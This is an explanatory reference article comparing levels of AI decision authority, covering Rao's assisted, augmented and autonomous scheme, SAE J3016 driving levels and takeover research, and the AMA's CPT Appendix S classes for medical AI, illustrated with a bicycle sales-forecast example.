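# Assisted, augmented and autonomous intelligence: how much authority AI holds in decisions

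## What do assisted, augmented and autonomous intelligence mean?

Assisted, augmented and autonomous intelligence are three levels of authority that an AI system can have in a decision. At the assisted level, the software does work for people, who make every decision. At the augmented level, the software's judgment goes into the decision alongside a person's. At the autonomous level, the software decides without a person approving individual cases. Anand Rao of the consulting firm PwC published this three-level scheme in May 2016 as advice for companies working out what they wanted from AI. Company lawyers have since applied it to boards of directors, and the coding of medical services has its own three-level version.

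The scheme sorts uses of AI by who holds the decision right, the authority to settle a question so that others act on the answer. A decision right differs from skill or influence. A consultant may know a market better than the chief executive and win every argument about it, but still hold no decision right, because the sales staff wait for the chief executive to decide.

### One sales forecast, three ways

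Suppose a bicycle maker needs a sales forecast for the next quarter, which the purchasing department will use to order frames and tyres. If the forecast is too high, the company is left with unsold bicycles, and if it is too low, the shops run out. A sales planner has made these forecasts for years.

With assisted intelligence, software collects the sales records, fills in missing weeks and draws the charts. The planner studies them, remembers that a large retailer is about to open six new shops, and writes down 12,000 bicycles. The purchasing department orders parts for that number.

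With augmented intelligence, a statistical model also produces a forecast, say 10,000 to the planner's 12,000, and the company has to settle on one number. It could average the two and order for 11,000. It could show the planner the model's figure and let the planner choose any number. Or it could use the model's figure unless the planner objects in writing. Much of the trouble with the word "augmented" arises because it covers all three arrangements, which give the model very different amounts of authority.

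With autonomous intelligence, the model's figure of 10,000 goes straight into the ordering system. The planner may review the errors at the end of each quarter and get the model replaced, but no one approves the number before the company spends money on it.

The question and the money at stake are the same at each level, and the model can be too, since the program that produced the figure 10,000 beside the planner would produce it without one. The level therefore doesn't measure how capable a system is. A crude rule such as "order what we sold last year" is autonomous if nobody checks the result, and a very good forecasting model is only assisting if the planner just uses it to tidy the spreadsheets. The levels differ in whose number the purchasing department acts on and in how the planner spends the working day.

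### Rao's scheme in his own terms

Rao led PwC's insurance analytics practice when he wrote *AI: Everywhere and Nowhere* (2016), the third in a series of blog posts, which the trade site Insurance Thought Leadership also carried. His examples of assisted intelligence are industrial robots and systems that take minutes, answer phones or search for information. The machine does tasks that people already did, only faster or better, and the decision rights are "solely with the humans." But Rao also writes that people at this level still make "some of the key decisions", which leaves open who makes the others. He probably did not count a robot's small choices about how to carry out a task as decisions.

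At the augmented level, the task itself changes, and people and machines learn from each other. Rao illustrates both with a project for a client that was about to introduce a new service. An AI system generated 200,000 go-to-market scenarios simulating how the launch might turn out, so the planning team could compare many options instead of arguing over a handful. According to Rao, the system learned a good deal and modelled the market around the service, while the decision-makers saw which assumptions the outcome was sensitive to and how feedback shaped adoption. He concludes that the human and the machine share the decision rights under these circumstances.

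That conclusion does not obviously follow. Nothing in the example shows the machine deciding anything, and Rao himself refers to the people as "the human decision-makers". He gave a fuller picture that December in *Five Myths and Facts about Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the Society of Actuaries. In it, an insurer considers whether and how to enter the market for "connected home" insurance. Human knowledge goes into a model of customers, competitors and technology. People supply the criteria, the software evaluates and optimises many strategies against them, and the results inform the people in what he calls an endless feedback loop. Here the software does have real influence over which options people consider, since they will probably never discuss a strategy that it ranks 150,000th. This may be the sharing Rao had in mind, but he does not say so explicitly.

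At the autonomous level, the machine holds the decision rights. Rao expects this to happen when people have come to trust the machine, as with a fully self-driving car, or when decisions come so fast that a human in the loop is "a liability", as in automated trading. Trust ought to rest on some evidence that the machine decides well. The need for speed doesn't provide that evidence, since a trader who stopped to approve every order would act after the price had moved, whether or not the algorithm was any good. Rao lists technical feasibility and the cost of building the system as further considerations.

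Rao's later *Strategist's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives a clear example of the handover. The Climate Corporation, a Silicon Valley software company, sold an app that divides farmland into plots ten metres square and works out how to get the best yield from each. A farmer in Illinois used it when choosing where to plant corn, but still made the decision. The company's more advanced product ran on its own. When a storm or drought hit a region, it lowered the local yield figures, and insured farmers got a cheque without filing a claim or needing an adjuster's approval.

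Even when AI acts autonomously, people still decide whether to give it that authority. Rao writes that the move to autonomous intelligence "will largely be in our hands". The bicycle maker that lets a model order its parts chose to do so and can reverse that choice.

### A continuum, and what that does to the borders

Rao presents the three levels as a continuum. Each sector, company and individual chooses a point on it, from no automation to full autonomy, and may gradually move towards autonomy or stay in the middle.

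The three levels lie on a continuum, so the borders between them are a matter of convention. The bicycle maker might let the model order inner tubes unsupervised but require the planner's approval for expensive electric bicycles. Or it might accept the model's figure automatically whenever it falls within 5 per cent of the planner's. Neither arrangement fits neatly into one level. A company can also drift close to autonomous forecasting without ever formally deciding to, if it widens the 5 per cent to 10 and later to 25.

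A deeper problem is that Rao used more than one test for placing a system on the continuum. In 2016 he asked who holds the decision rights and whether the task changes. By 2017 he was defining the levels by what they let a business do. Assisted intelligence improves what people and organisations already do, augmented intelligence lets them do things they otherwise could not, and autonomous intelligence means machines that act on their own. One of the assisted examples in the 2017 guide is a carmaker's simulation of consumer behaviour, which gives the company more than 200,000 variations to consider when it designs a launch. It may well be the same project as the one with 200,000 scenarios that Rao placed one level higher in 2016. The new test explains the change, since carmakers designed launches long before they had simulations. Rao also says in the guide that the transition between the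 forms is "not clean-cut".

PwC has used the 2017 definitions in material for general readers. Its example of assisted intelligence is satellite navigation. Its example of augmented intelligence is ride-sharing, because such businesses could not exist without the programs that organise them. That is true, but it doesn't show who has authority over decisions. If a program pairs drivers with passengers and nobody approves each pairing, it is autonomous under the 2016 test of decision rights. That test is more useful for questions about oversight, because whether a service is new doesn't determine who could have stopped a bad decision.

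### Augmentation before Rao

The idea behind the middle level is much older, and its early proponents kept the person in charge. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, described a partnership between people and computers that would sit between machines that merely extend a human operator's arm or eye and machines that think for themselves. He recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and making other people's measurements comparable. Computers could do that work, while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results, "at least in the early years". He expected the partnership to last perhaps 10 years, or perhaps 500, before machines outdid people at most kinds of thought. Two years later Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*,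 defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and derive solutions. He imagined an architect designing a building at a large screen, helped by a computer he called the "clerk". The clerk calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect goes on making the design decisions. Because the architect holds the decision rights, this famous early picture of augmentation belongs at Rao's assisted level.

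### Does the machine share the decision right?

Rao says that person and machine share decision rights at the augmented level. Floris Mertens, a researcher in financial law at Ghent University, uses Rao's three levels in *When Machines Call the Shots* (2023), but writes that augmented AI contributes to a board's core judgment work and "does not enjoy standalone decision rights". In Mertens's account, directors use the AI's output to inform themselves and then decide, which leaves little for the AI to share. A generous reader could still reconcile the two descriptions, because a right held jointly is not a standalone right for either party. Florian Möslein's *Robots in the Boardroom* repeats Rao's wording about sharing but, for legal purposes, merges the assisted and augmented levels into a single category of support, in which directors delegate "only certain (if any) decision rights". The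 words "if any" leave open whether augmented AI holds any decision rights, which is where Rao and Mertens seem to differ.

Many others use "augmented" as Mertens does. IEEE's *Augmented Intelligence*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body, reserves the term for systems in which a human makes the final decision. *To successfully integrate AI into strategic decision-making processes*, from the business school ESCP, likewise leaves the final decision to executives. But RTInsights' *Real-Time Systems Spectrum of Human-Machine Options* (2021) uses the word for systems in which the machine acts first, within narrow limits. Its assisted fraud detector alerts a human, who then decides what to do, whereas its augmented one holds the payment until a human approves it. Similarly, an assisted car beeps when it leaves its lane, and an augmented car also steers gently back.

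The same bicycle forecast therefore looks different depending on whose definition the company has adopted.

| Definition of "augmented" | What happens to the forecast | Who settles the number |
|---|---|---|
| Rao, 2016 | The planner and the model both contribute, and the order depends on both | The two together |
| Mertens and IEEE | The planner reads the model's 10,000 and then writes down a figure | The planner |
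| RTInsights | The software freezes an order that looks too large until the planner has ruled on it | The software for the moment, then the planner |
| Rao, 2017 | The company forecasts something it never could before, such as daily demand in every shop | The definition leaves this open |

Defining "share" resolves part of the disagreement. If the company averages the two forecasts, the planner cannot settle the number alone, so the model has authority in the ordinary sense. The same is true if an order requires both the planner and the model to agree. If the planner is free to ignore the model, the model has influence but no authority, and Mertens's description is right. Rao's 200,000 scenarios also seem to be a case of influence, so his best-known example fits Mertens's definition better than his own.

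Another way to be exact is to split the decision into parts. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research, draws on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies and divides a decision into three activities: framing the problem and the criteria for success, acting (which runs from gathering information to carrying out the approved steps), and learning from the outcome. A company can assign each activity separately. At the telecommunications provider One New Zealand, an AI agent analyses network data and recommends how to manage power, while people handle the framing and learning and lead the decision. In the company's customer app, AI agents resolve more than 60 per cent of questions within limits set by its leaders, including never getting a customer's price wrong. Saying only that people and AI "share" decisions at this company would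 hide this difference.

Augmented intelligence, defined broadly enough to cover both views, is AI that contributes its own judgment to the decision itself alongside a person's, whether or not anyone has to follow the AI's judgment.

### Why the answer matters for responsibility

Suppose the bicycle maker averages the two forecasts, orders parts for 11,000 bicycles and sells 7,000. The planner can truthfully say that 11,000 was not their forecast, and it was not the model's either. Whoever chose the averaging rule may have the most to explain, but that person may not have looked at a forecast in years. If the planner had held the whole decision right, with the model as an adviser, the planner would be accountable for the order, including any part of the mistake that came from the model.

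Mertens's reading seems simpler for this purpose, because a human always makes the decision. But in *Augmented Intelligence, Augmented Responsibility?*, Lüthi, Matt and colleagues (2023) find that responsibility can be lost even when employees always decide whether to accept or reject the software's suggestions. If recruiting software makes biased recommendations, the firm that uses it can say that its staff had little control over how the software works, and the firm that built it can say that it had no control over how the customer used it. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, Lüthi and colleagues hold that a firm deserves blame only if it faced a morally significant choice, could judge the options, and had enough control to act on its judgment. Each firm disputes, with some justification, that it had enough control.

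Their remedy is to look at what each firm could have done to make the system respond to moral reasons. The builder decides which values go into the design and whether users can intervene for reasons of their own, for instance by inspecting every applicant when the recommendations look unfair. The customer decides which product to buy and whether its staff use that power to intervene. A builder is responsible if it leaves out the means to intervene, and a customer is responsible if it has the means but doesn't use them. This is an ethical theory about what firms owe, and courts need not follow it. But it does show that "a human made the final decision" is only part of an answer about responsibility.

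Company law is stricter with directors. *Ownership and Trust*, a paper on AI-augmented board decisions, starts from the principle that the law expects board members to "fully own their decision". One New Zealand applies a version of this principle to management, according to MIT CISR. The company deploys no AI agent without a named business owner who is accountable for its outcomes. For an agent that reconciles accounts, the owner was the chief financial officer. This makes it clear who is accountable for the agent, even when it is hard to say who holds the right to decide. Empirical evidence on how best to divide decision rights is limited, according to MIT CISR's outline of its research project *Decision Rights, Autonomy, and Value in the Agentic AI Enterprise*.

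### Authority on paper and authority in practice

A system's formal level is the authority it has on paper, for example in a job description or a contract. Its effective level is the authority it has in practice, including what it gains from people's habit of agreeing with it. If a planner may change the model's forecast but has not done so in three years, the system is formally augmented but effectively close to autonomous. This gap alone does not prove that anything has gone wrong, since the model may have been right every time. Military writers have the same concern about command. National Defense University's *Losing the Loop* matches levels of autonomy to human roles to show, among other things, "where authority diffuses".

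Three phrases describe a person's role in a system's decisions. A person in the loop approves each decision, as the planner does by signing off every forecast. A person on the loop watches the system and can intervene, so the orders go out unless the planner stops them. A person out of the loop takes no part in individual decisions, though they may have chosen the system and may read a yearly report on it. Autonomous intelligence, as Rao defines it, leaves people on the loop or out of it. The phrases describe people's formal roles rather than how closely they check the decisions, so a planner who signs every forecast without reading it is still in the loop.

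Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. For example, the planner might have the retailer's letter about the six new shops, know that the model has no data on them, and still accept its figure of 10,000. The term doesn't apply when the machine is right, or when it is wrong but nobody could have known.

Deskilling is the loss of a person's unaided ability through reliance on a machine. After five years of adjusting the model's forecasts, the planner may no longer be able to produce a decent one from the raw sales records. Deskilling develops more slowly than automation bias, which can affect a planner with intact skills on the first day. It may go unnoticed until the model is out of service and the planner has to forecast without it.

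## How do the three levels compare with the levels of automated driving?

The best-known levels of automation are those for driving, which run from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the machine can drive anywhere a person could. Rao's assisted level roughly corresponds to the lower driving levels and his autonomous level to the upper ones. His augmented level has no counterpart, because at the one driving level that looks like a midpoint, car and driver take turns rather than driving together. Central to the driving levels is the fallback, the engineers' term for whoever or whatever must take over from an automated system. The bicycle maker needs a fallback too, because somebody still has to produce a forecast when its model goes out of service.

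### The six levels of driving

The levels of automated driving come from J3016, a standard that the engineering society SAE International first issued in 2014. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), dates from April 2021 and was developed with ISO, the international standards body. In September 2026, the British catalogue entry for the joint text, BSI's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), listed it as "Current, Under Review". Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to the German standards body DIN, but no later edition has appeared.

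SAE classifies a system by how much of the "dynamic driving task" it performs. This task is everything a driver does from moment to moment to operate a car in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for and responding to hazards, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling. It excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel. To rank above Level 0, a system must also do its part continuously. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, and basic cruise control holds a speed without reacting to other traffic, so a car with only these features is at Level 0.

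Every system below Level 5 has an operational design domain, the set of conditions its maker designed it for. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. When a system fails or the car is about to leave its design domain, someone or something must perform the fallback, which means either continuing to drive or bringing the car to a stable stop, such as parking on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on. SAE calls this stop a minimal risk condition.

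At Level 1, the system either steers or controls the speed, and the driver does everything else. At Level 2, it does both, but the driver watches the road and must be ready to step in at any moment. At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task, including monitoring the road, in the conditions it was designed for. The person in the driver's seat can look away but has to take over when the system alerts them. At Level 4, the system also provides its own fallback, so everyone in the car is a passenger and can sleep. A Level 5 system isn't limited to particular conditions, although it may still pull over and wait during a blizzard that no human driver could manage.

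Levels 2 and 3 require different kinds of attention. A Level 2 driver monitors the road, while a Level 3 user only has to be "receptive", which SAE compares to noticing a fire alarm without having watched it beforehand. The Level 3 user must also notice obvious faults that trigger no request to take over, such as a burst tyre pulling the car to the left.

A driving level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can have Level 1 cruise control, Level 3 driving in traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. As with Rao's levels, a higher number doesn't mean more capable technology. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to engineer.

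The driving levels are also formal levels. SAE assigns roles according to the system's design and the instructions to its user, whatever the user actually does. Someone who falls asleep while a Level 3 system is driving is still formally the fallback. The effective level is then closer to Level 4, but the system can't reliably act as its own fallback.

### Matching the two schemes

| Driving level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Fallback | Closest of Rao's levels |
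|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | None, or assisted if the car gives warnings |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Assisted |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Assisted in responsibility, though the machine acts |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person, when asked | No good match |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Autonomous within the design domain |
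| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Autonomous |

Level 1 fits the assisted level easily. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a distance from the car in front while the driver steers, watches the road and makes all other decisions.

Level 2 fits less well. The driver does not approve each movement of the steering wheel, and so is on the loop rather than in it. An equivalent at the bicycle maker would be software that placed orders all day while the planner watched each one and stopped the bad ones. Such software would have much more authority than Rao's minute-taking software. But the Level 2 driver must deal with whatever the machine misses, and the system must disengage as soon as the driver wants it to. If small steering corrections count as carrying out a task, as a factory robot's movements probably do for Rao, the driver still makes the decisions.

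In a 2021 interview with SAE International, Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, gave the example of General Motors' Super Cruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. It is Level 2 because it does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong, so the driver is still responsible for watching the road. A camera checks that the driver is paying attention, and the system switches itself off if the driver is not.

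Levels 4 and 5 resemble autonomous intelligence, since the machine drives without anyone supervising it. Under J3016, a Level 3 system must give up control immediately when the user asks, but a Level 4 system may first finish a manoeuvre if the car is in the middle of a tight bend or in a fast convoy with small gaps. For those few seconds the passenger cannot override the machine, which makes this a clearer case of a machine holding a decision right than most of Rao's examples. The passenger or the fleet operator still chooses the destination.

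SAE avoids the word "autonomous". It objects that people use the word for everything from Level 1 up, that some vehicles called autonomous depend on outside communication, and that a driving system obeys its users' commands and so does not govern itself. Rao needs only a narrower sense, in which a machine is autonomous if it makes a particular decision without a person's approval. Such a machine can follow human instructions about where to go and still be autonomous about when to brake.

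No driving level matches augmented intelligence, where a decision combines a person's judgment with a machine's output. Level 2 comes closest, because the driver and the machine both track the road. But the driver either lets the machine continue or overrides it, so the driver's judgment is not combined with the machine's output.

Level 3 is in the middle of the numbering, but at that level the machine and the person work in sequence. The machine performs the whole task, and the person takes over if it reaches a limit. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute for explaining automation to drivers. The scheme distinguishes assisted, automated and autonomous driving, so two of its three names are the same as Rao's. In the automated mode, however, the car has full responsibility until it asks the driver to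 resume, so this mode is Level 3 and has little to do with augmentation.

Engineers have designed driving systems that do resemble augmentation. In haptic shared control, the driver and the machine apply force to the steering wheel at the same time, and the driver can feel which way the machine is steering. The car's path depends on both, much as an averaged forecast depends on both the planner and the model. Kim and colleagues list haptic shared control among the forms of collaboration that J3016 does not adequately address.

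RTInsights' example of augmented intelligence, a car that steers gently back into its lane, doesn't help with the comparison either. SAE doesn't count momentary lane-keeping interventions as sustained automation, so that car is at Level 0, along with the one that only beeps.

### Fast feedback on the road, slow feedback elsewhere

A more basic difficulty is that driving is an unusual kind of decision-making. It is one continuous task made up of thousands of small corrections, and most mistakes become obvious within seconds. If the car drifts towards the kerb, the driver sees it and steers back, usually before any harm occurs.

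A bank that grants a loan may wait months or years to find out whether the borrower repays. If it refuses the loan, it will probably never find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. A doctor may learn that a diagnosis was wrong only when the patient returns, or not at all if the patient goes to another hospital. A good investment decision can lose money and a bad one can make money, so even the outcome may not show whether the decision was a mistake.

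A person watching a Level 2 car can spot an error in time to correct it. But a loan officer who watches software approve 200 loans in a morning will see nothing go wrong, even if 30 of the borrowers later default. To find the errors, the officer has to examine the applications independently or wait for the repayment records. Having a person watch while a machine acts, as at Level 2, is therefore much less useful in a bank than on the road. Even a fully alert supervisor would miss these errors, so lapses of attention in offices and clinics are a separate problem.

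When software passes an unusual loan application to a person, that person can spend an afternoon on it, whereas a driver taking over a moving car has a few seconds. Evidence that drivers struggle to take over quickly should therefore not carry much weight in judging a bank that gives its staff plenty of time to review applications.

The fallback when automation fails also differs. A car can usually stop, and stopping is usually safer than continuing without a competent driver. Many organisations have no equally safe fallback. If a diagnostic system stops working, the patient remains ill. If the bicycle maker's software does not place an order, the company has in effect decided to order nothing, which could be a very bad decision.

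The two schemes also cover different parts of the decision. J3016 leaves out the strategic choices of whether, when and where to travel, whereas Rao's main examples are strategic, such as how to launch a service or whether to enter an insurance market. SAE acknowledges that a fleet of driverless taxis might automate timing, routes and even the choice of destination, but it treats these as serving purposes that the operator has defined. Deciding on such purposes is most of a board of directors' job, and the driving levels do not cover it.

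### Level 3 as a test of the middle

Level 3 is still a useful test of one kind of middle level, in which a person is free to do something else but must take over on request. It is difficult to decide how long the person needs. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles, published between 2010 and 2025, on how drivers regain control from automated cars. It distinguishes takeover time (how long the driver takes) from the time budget (how long the system allows before it reaches its limit).

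Studies measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually identify as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10 per cent of its travel. An earlier meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases, which the review discusses, gave an overall average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Times within studies also typically have a long tail of slow drivers, so a system designed for the average driver would fail many of the others. Takeover time also covers only the period until a driver starts to act, and someone can start to steer before understanding what the other cars are doing.

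In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. When they were also holding a phone conversation, they averaged 2.76 and 3.66 seconds, so heavy traffic slowed them much more than the conversation did. The experiment found no significant difference between younger and older drivers, but another found that older drivers took longer when they had been reading.

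Many researchers have tested a time budget of 7 seconds, during which a car travelling at 120 kilometres per hour covers about 233 metres. Some concluded that this was too short for drivers to understand the situation properly. Liang and colleagues list budgets recommended in individual studies, which range from 5 to 15 seconds. They calculate that the average driver needed 2.65 seconds to begin taking over, and that subtracting takeover times from the recommended budgets leaves a further 6 seconds.

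Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the time budget rises above what the driver needs, then get worse if it becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who receives a request long before any visible problem may treat it as a false alarm. The curve is qualitative, so it doesn't give a best number of seconds, and studies judge success differently. One study found 10 seconds acceptable for safety and efficiency. In another, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15 based on how the takeover felt. Liang and colleagues propose that cars predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. To do that, the car would have to estimate in real time how distracted its driver is, but measures of a driver's mental state are still at an early stage.

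Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, a car must wait at least 10 seconds after an unanswered takeover request before beginning a minimum-risk manoeuvre, except in a severe failure. That is longer than the 8.65-second sum of the average takeover time and the average buffer, but only about half the average in the slowest study. J3016 sets a looser expectation, that a Level 3 system will keep driving for "at least several seconds". China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reports that the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems received formal approval in June 2026.

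The experiments may make Level 3 look harder than it should be, because many of them put drivers a few seconds from a collision. Wendling says that a Level 3 car has to manage all urgent, safety-critical situations itself and hand over only afterwards, a requirement that Germany has put into law. A car that did this reliably would rarely produce the emergencies that the experiments simulate. The experiments may also make Level 3 look easier than it is, because volunteers in a driving simulator know they are being studied and can expect something to happen, unlike a commuter after 200 uneventful trips.

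Drivers can also lose track of whether they or the car should be driving. In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) had 16 people drive a modified Volvo on a public highway in Gothenburg in September 2022. The car offered manual driving, Level 2 and a simulated Level 3, in which a driver hidden in the back seat took control whenever the participant switched it on. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study. Each session lasted about 45 minutes, including about 8 minutes of simulated Level 3 driving. The researchers filmed the participants, asked them to think aloud and interviewed them afterwards.

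Participants switched Level 2 off by accident, were unsure which mode they were in after leaving Level 3, and sometimes misjudged the current mode. The two modes look similar from the driver's seat because the car steers itself and keeps its distance in both, but the driver's duties differ. A driver who believes the car is at Level 3 may stop watching the road when it is actually at Level 2 and nobody else is watching.

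The study is small, and its design could have caused some of the confusion. For safety reasons, participants had to leave Level 3 by holding down two buttons and were not allowed to use the brake or the steering wheel, which many drivers would use instinctively. They also had only a short introduction to the car, although the researchers meant this to resemble collecting a new car from a dealer. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which drivers who alternated between partial and conditional automation made more mode errors than drivers who had only partial automation. Neither study shows how often such errors lead to crashes.

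These findings apply most directly to software that decides alone until it meets a case it cannot handle. If the bicycle maker's system places routine orders and refers strange ones to the planner, the planner needs to know which orders are waiting, needs enough time to deal with them, and must not assume that the software has already done so. The findings apply much less to a planner and a model that both forecast every quarter, because the planner has thought about the question before any disagreement arises and doesn't need to catch up.

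### The retreat from Level 3 and the state of Level 4

In 2026 Mercedes-Benz and BMW dropped their Level 3 systems, Drive Pilot and Personal Pilot L3, from updated models. Press reports attributed the decisions to high costs and weak demand. Mercedes-Benz has continued to expand its driver assistance. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that the company is introducing MB.Drive Assist Pro, which assists the driver throughout a trip, in the United States, with early access in some Californian cities from December 2026.

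The commercial reasons, cost and weak demand, do not show that customers took over badly, but the need for a human fallback may have contributed to the weak demand. A Level 3 buyer pays for time free from watching the road, but gets it only in limited conditions, such as motorway traffic jams, and has to stay awake and ready to take over throughout. Buyers may have decided that this was not worth much. Or the systems may just have cost too much for the few journeys on which they worked. Sales figures alone can't separate these explanations. It would help to know how many customers would have bought Level 3 at a lower price, and how existing customers responded to takeover requests.

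At Level 3, control passes between the driver and the machine, so even proof that the handovers had failed would be weak evidence that shared control fails when the two steer together. It would be weaker evidence still about a doctor and a diagnostic program reading the same scan.

Level 4 taxis, by contrast, are already in commercial use. Waymo in the United States and Pony.ai in China carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, within areas that the companies have chosen. People still help remotely, and the kind of help they give determines the level. Wendling gives the example of a car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. If someone in a control centre steers it past with a joystick, the car is at Level 3, because it relied on a remote driver. If that person only sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, it is at Level 4. Heavy trucks are further from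 general use. Walford reported in August 2026 that PlusAI aimed to deploy factory-built Level 4 trucks commercially in 2027.

### Do the driving levels ignore teamwork?

Critics of J3016 object that it describes what the machine does and neglects how people and machines work together. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim and colleagues collect several versions of this complaint. Some critics say the levels present automation as a straight line along which machines replace people, with full replacement as the goal. Others say the scheme has no place for a driver who intervenes occasionally or steers jointly with the machine. Kim and colleagues add their own evidence from a workshop with seven European experts and from company websites and owners' manuals.

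They found manufacturers advertising "L2+" systems, a label that makes a Level 2 system sound almost like Level 3. The owners' manuals they examined for Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, used brand names and didn't mention the SAE levels. They also cite a survey from before the first Level 3 car reached the European market, in which 92 per cent of European consumers thought they could already buy a self-driving car. The survey shows widespread confusion but not that J3016 caused it, and brand names containing "pilot" and enthusiastic news reports are at least as plausible a cause. Seven experts are also too few to establish how drivers in general understand the levels.

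SAE answers part of the objection in the standard, J3016. Its levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal", so Level 4 is not better than Level 2, and manufacturers have no duty to progress from one level to the next. J3016 sets no requirements, and failing to meet the definition of Level 4 does not make a system unsafe. Wendling calls the standard a convention that "could be other than it is", written for engineers rather than the public. She also rejects "Level 2-Plus" because, in her view, the person in the driver's seat either has to watch the road or doesn't.

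This is a good reply to the charge that J3016 tells companies to replace drivers, but it is less convincing on whether the levels form a ranking. People tend to read numbers from 0 to 5 as a scale, and SAE's own account of how it developed the levels refers to "a step-wise progression". Even if a higher level is not better, the machine does take on more of the driving task with each level up to Level 4.

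SAE defines each level by the roles of the user and the system, so the charge that it ignores people is also too strong. Levels 3 and 4 differ only in whether a person has to be ready to take over. The definitions leave out how well the user and the system perform those roles together. Two cars could both be Level 3 even if one gives clear requests that drivers nearly always answer and the other confuses them. Drivers would care about that difference, but J3016 is a classification system, and SAE could reasonably leave the matter to safety standards and testing.

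Kim and colleagues propose replacing J3016's single scale with two descriptions, one of the system's abilities and the conditions it can handle, and one of the person's duties. The public would see only a few modes, such as manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. SAE concedes that its levels combine two separate dimensions for simplicity, and it already asks engineers to state the design domain along with the level. The proposed modes would tell drivers more directly whether they have to watch the road, but haptic shared control would not fit clearly into any of them, because the driver is neither merely assisted nor merely supervising.

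Neither version would let an outsider determine a feature's level by testing the car, because SAE defines the level by what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. A prototype built for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver watches the road, ready to brake.

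## How is a real system assigned to a level?

US doctors and hospitals bill for their services with codes from Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), which the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. Since January 2022, CPT has included a classification of medical AI called Appendix S, with three classes whose names closely resemble Rao's: assistive, augmentative and autonomous. Appendix S classifies software by its output, whereas Rao classifies it by who decides, so the same product can be autonomous under one scheme and augmented under the other. Engineers and researchers have proposed several other scales, which split authority into finer steps or rate different parts of a system separately. All of them describe a system's formal level, and finding its effective level requires observing the people who use it.

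### The AMA's three classes

Anyone who wants a CPT code for a service has to apply to a panel at the AMA. If the service uses AI, the applicant consults Appendix S to word the application, and the panel uses it in its review. According to *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (2022), the purpose was to have distinct codes that match a device's output, describe how doctor and device interact, and "foster appropriate payment".

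Only one AI code existed when the panel received the taxonomy in 2021. By June 2026 the panel had accepted 43, for code years 2021 to 2028, in fields including cardiology, eye care and insulin dosing, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. Most AI services start with a temporary code, which lets doctors report them while researchers collect the evidence needed for a permanent one. The 43 codes therefore include many for services that still lack this evidence.

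The definitions in the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which the panel revised in May 2026, depend on the term "derived parameter", which means a number or category that the software produces, such as an index, a score or a classification.

Assistive software provides clinically relevant data without deriving a parameter or drawing a conclusion. A doctor or another qualified health professional must interpret the output and write the report.

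Augmentative software derives a parameter that is "qualitatively different than the input", so adding, averaging or measuring is not enough. The applicant must also document that the output contributes to patient management. If doctors already use an equivalent measure, the software's output should match it. If the measure is new, the applicant should show that it affects how doctors manage patients.

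Autonomous software derives parameters and also interprets them, with no doctor involved at the time. Its output should establish a definitive diagnosis, or recommend or start a specific treatment. The AMA divides this class into three levels:

- At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a doctor decides whether to implement or reject it.
- At Level II, the software is about to act, and a doctor has a reasonable opportunity to stop it first, for example after an alert.
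- At Level III, the software acts, and continues unless a doctor intervenes. Doctors review its performance, typically over many interventions.

### What the 2026 revision changed

The earlier text, which the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) reproduces, classified software by "the work performed by the machine". Assistive machines detected data, augmentative ones analysed or quantified it, and autonomous ones interpreted it. This test is flawed because nearly all software analyses something. A program can't find a suspicious shadow on a scan without analysing the scan, yet the AMA's table listed assistive software as doing no analysis.

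Over more than four years of applications, the AMA had found that applicants and reviewers were unsure of the boundaries between the classes, particularly between assistive and augmentative. Doctors also wanted to know when they had to interpret an output themselves. The panel replaced "machine" with "software output(s)" throughout and defined the main terms. For example, "automatically" now refers only to how the algorithm turns input into output, so a program can work automatically without doing anything to a patient.

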